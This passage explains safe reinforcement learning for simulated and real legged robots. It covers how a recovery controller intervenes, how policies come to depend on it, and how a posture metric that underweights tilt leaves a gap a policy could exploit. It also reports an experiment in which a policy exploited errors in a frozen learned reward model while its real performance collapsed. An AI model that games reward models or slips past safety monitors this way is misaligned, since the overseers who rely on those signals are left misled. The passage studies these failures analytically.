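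With SafeExplorer, the recovery controller had almost stopped intervening on HalfCheetah and the Ant by the end of training, but it still controlled the Go1 for about 5 percent of steps. Daneshmand and colleagues then tested the policies with the controller switched off. The Ant still walked well and fell far less often than one trained with PPO. The Go1 received less reward than it had with the controller on, so its policy still partly depended on the controller. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the controller as a permanent part of the robot, so some dependence is acceptable as long as the controller keeps working.

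A safeguard can also define danger too narrowly. SafeExplorer measures the Ant's distance from its normal posture by combining height and tilt, but gives tilt very little weight. By the paper's formula, turning the Ant upside down adds only about 0.03 to a distance that may reach about 0.4 by the end of training. The recovery controller therefore responds almost entirely to height, and a policy could learn to walk at a steep tilt without triggering it.

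In an experiment with MCVL, a policy exploited a learned reward model of the kind the safeguard uses. The check on new experience was removed, and simulated Ants were trained on a frozen reward model. In one of ten runs, the policy found errors in the model. Its predicted reward rose far above anything the Ant could earn, while its actual performance collapsed.

In simulation, engineers can switch the safeguard off to see whether the robot depends on it, as Daneshmand and colleagues did. On a real robot, that test could cause the falls that the safeguard is meant to prevent. Engineers can instead record each time the safeguard takes over, but if takeovers become less frequent, the robot may have become safer or it may have learned a dangerous behaviour that the safeguard does not detect.
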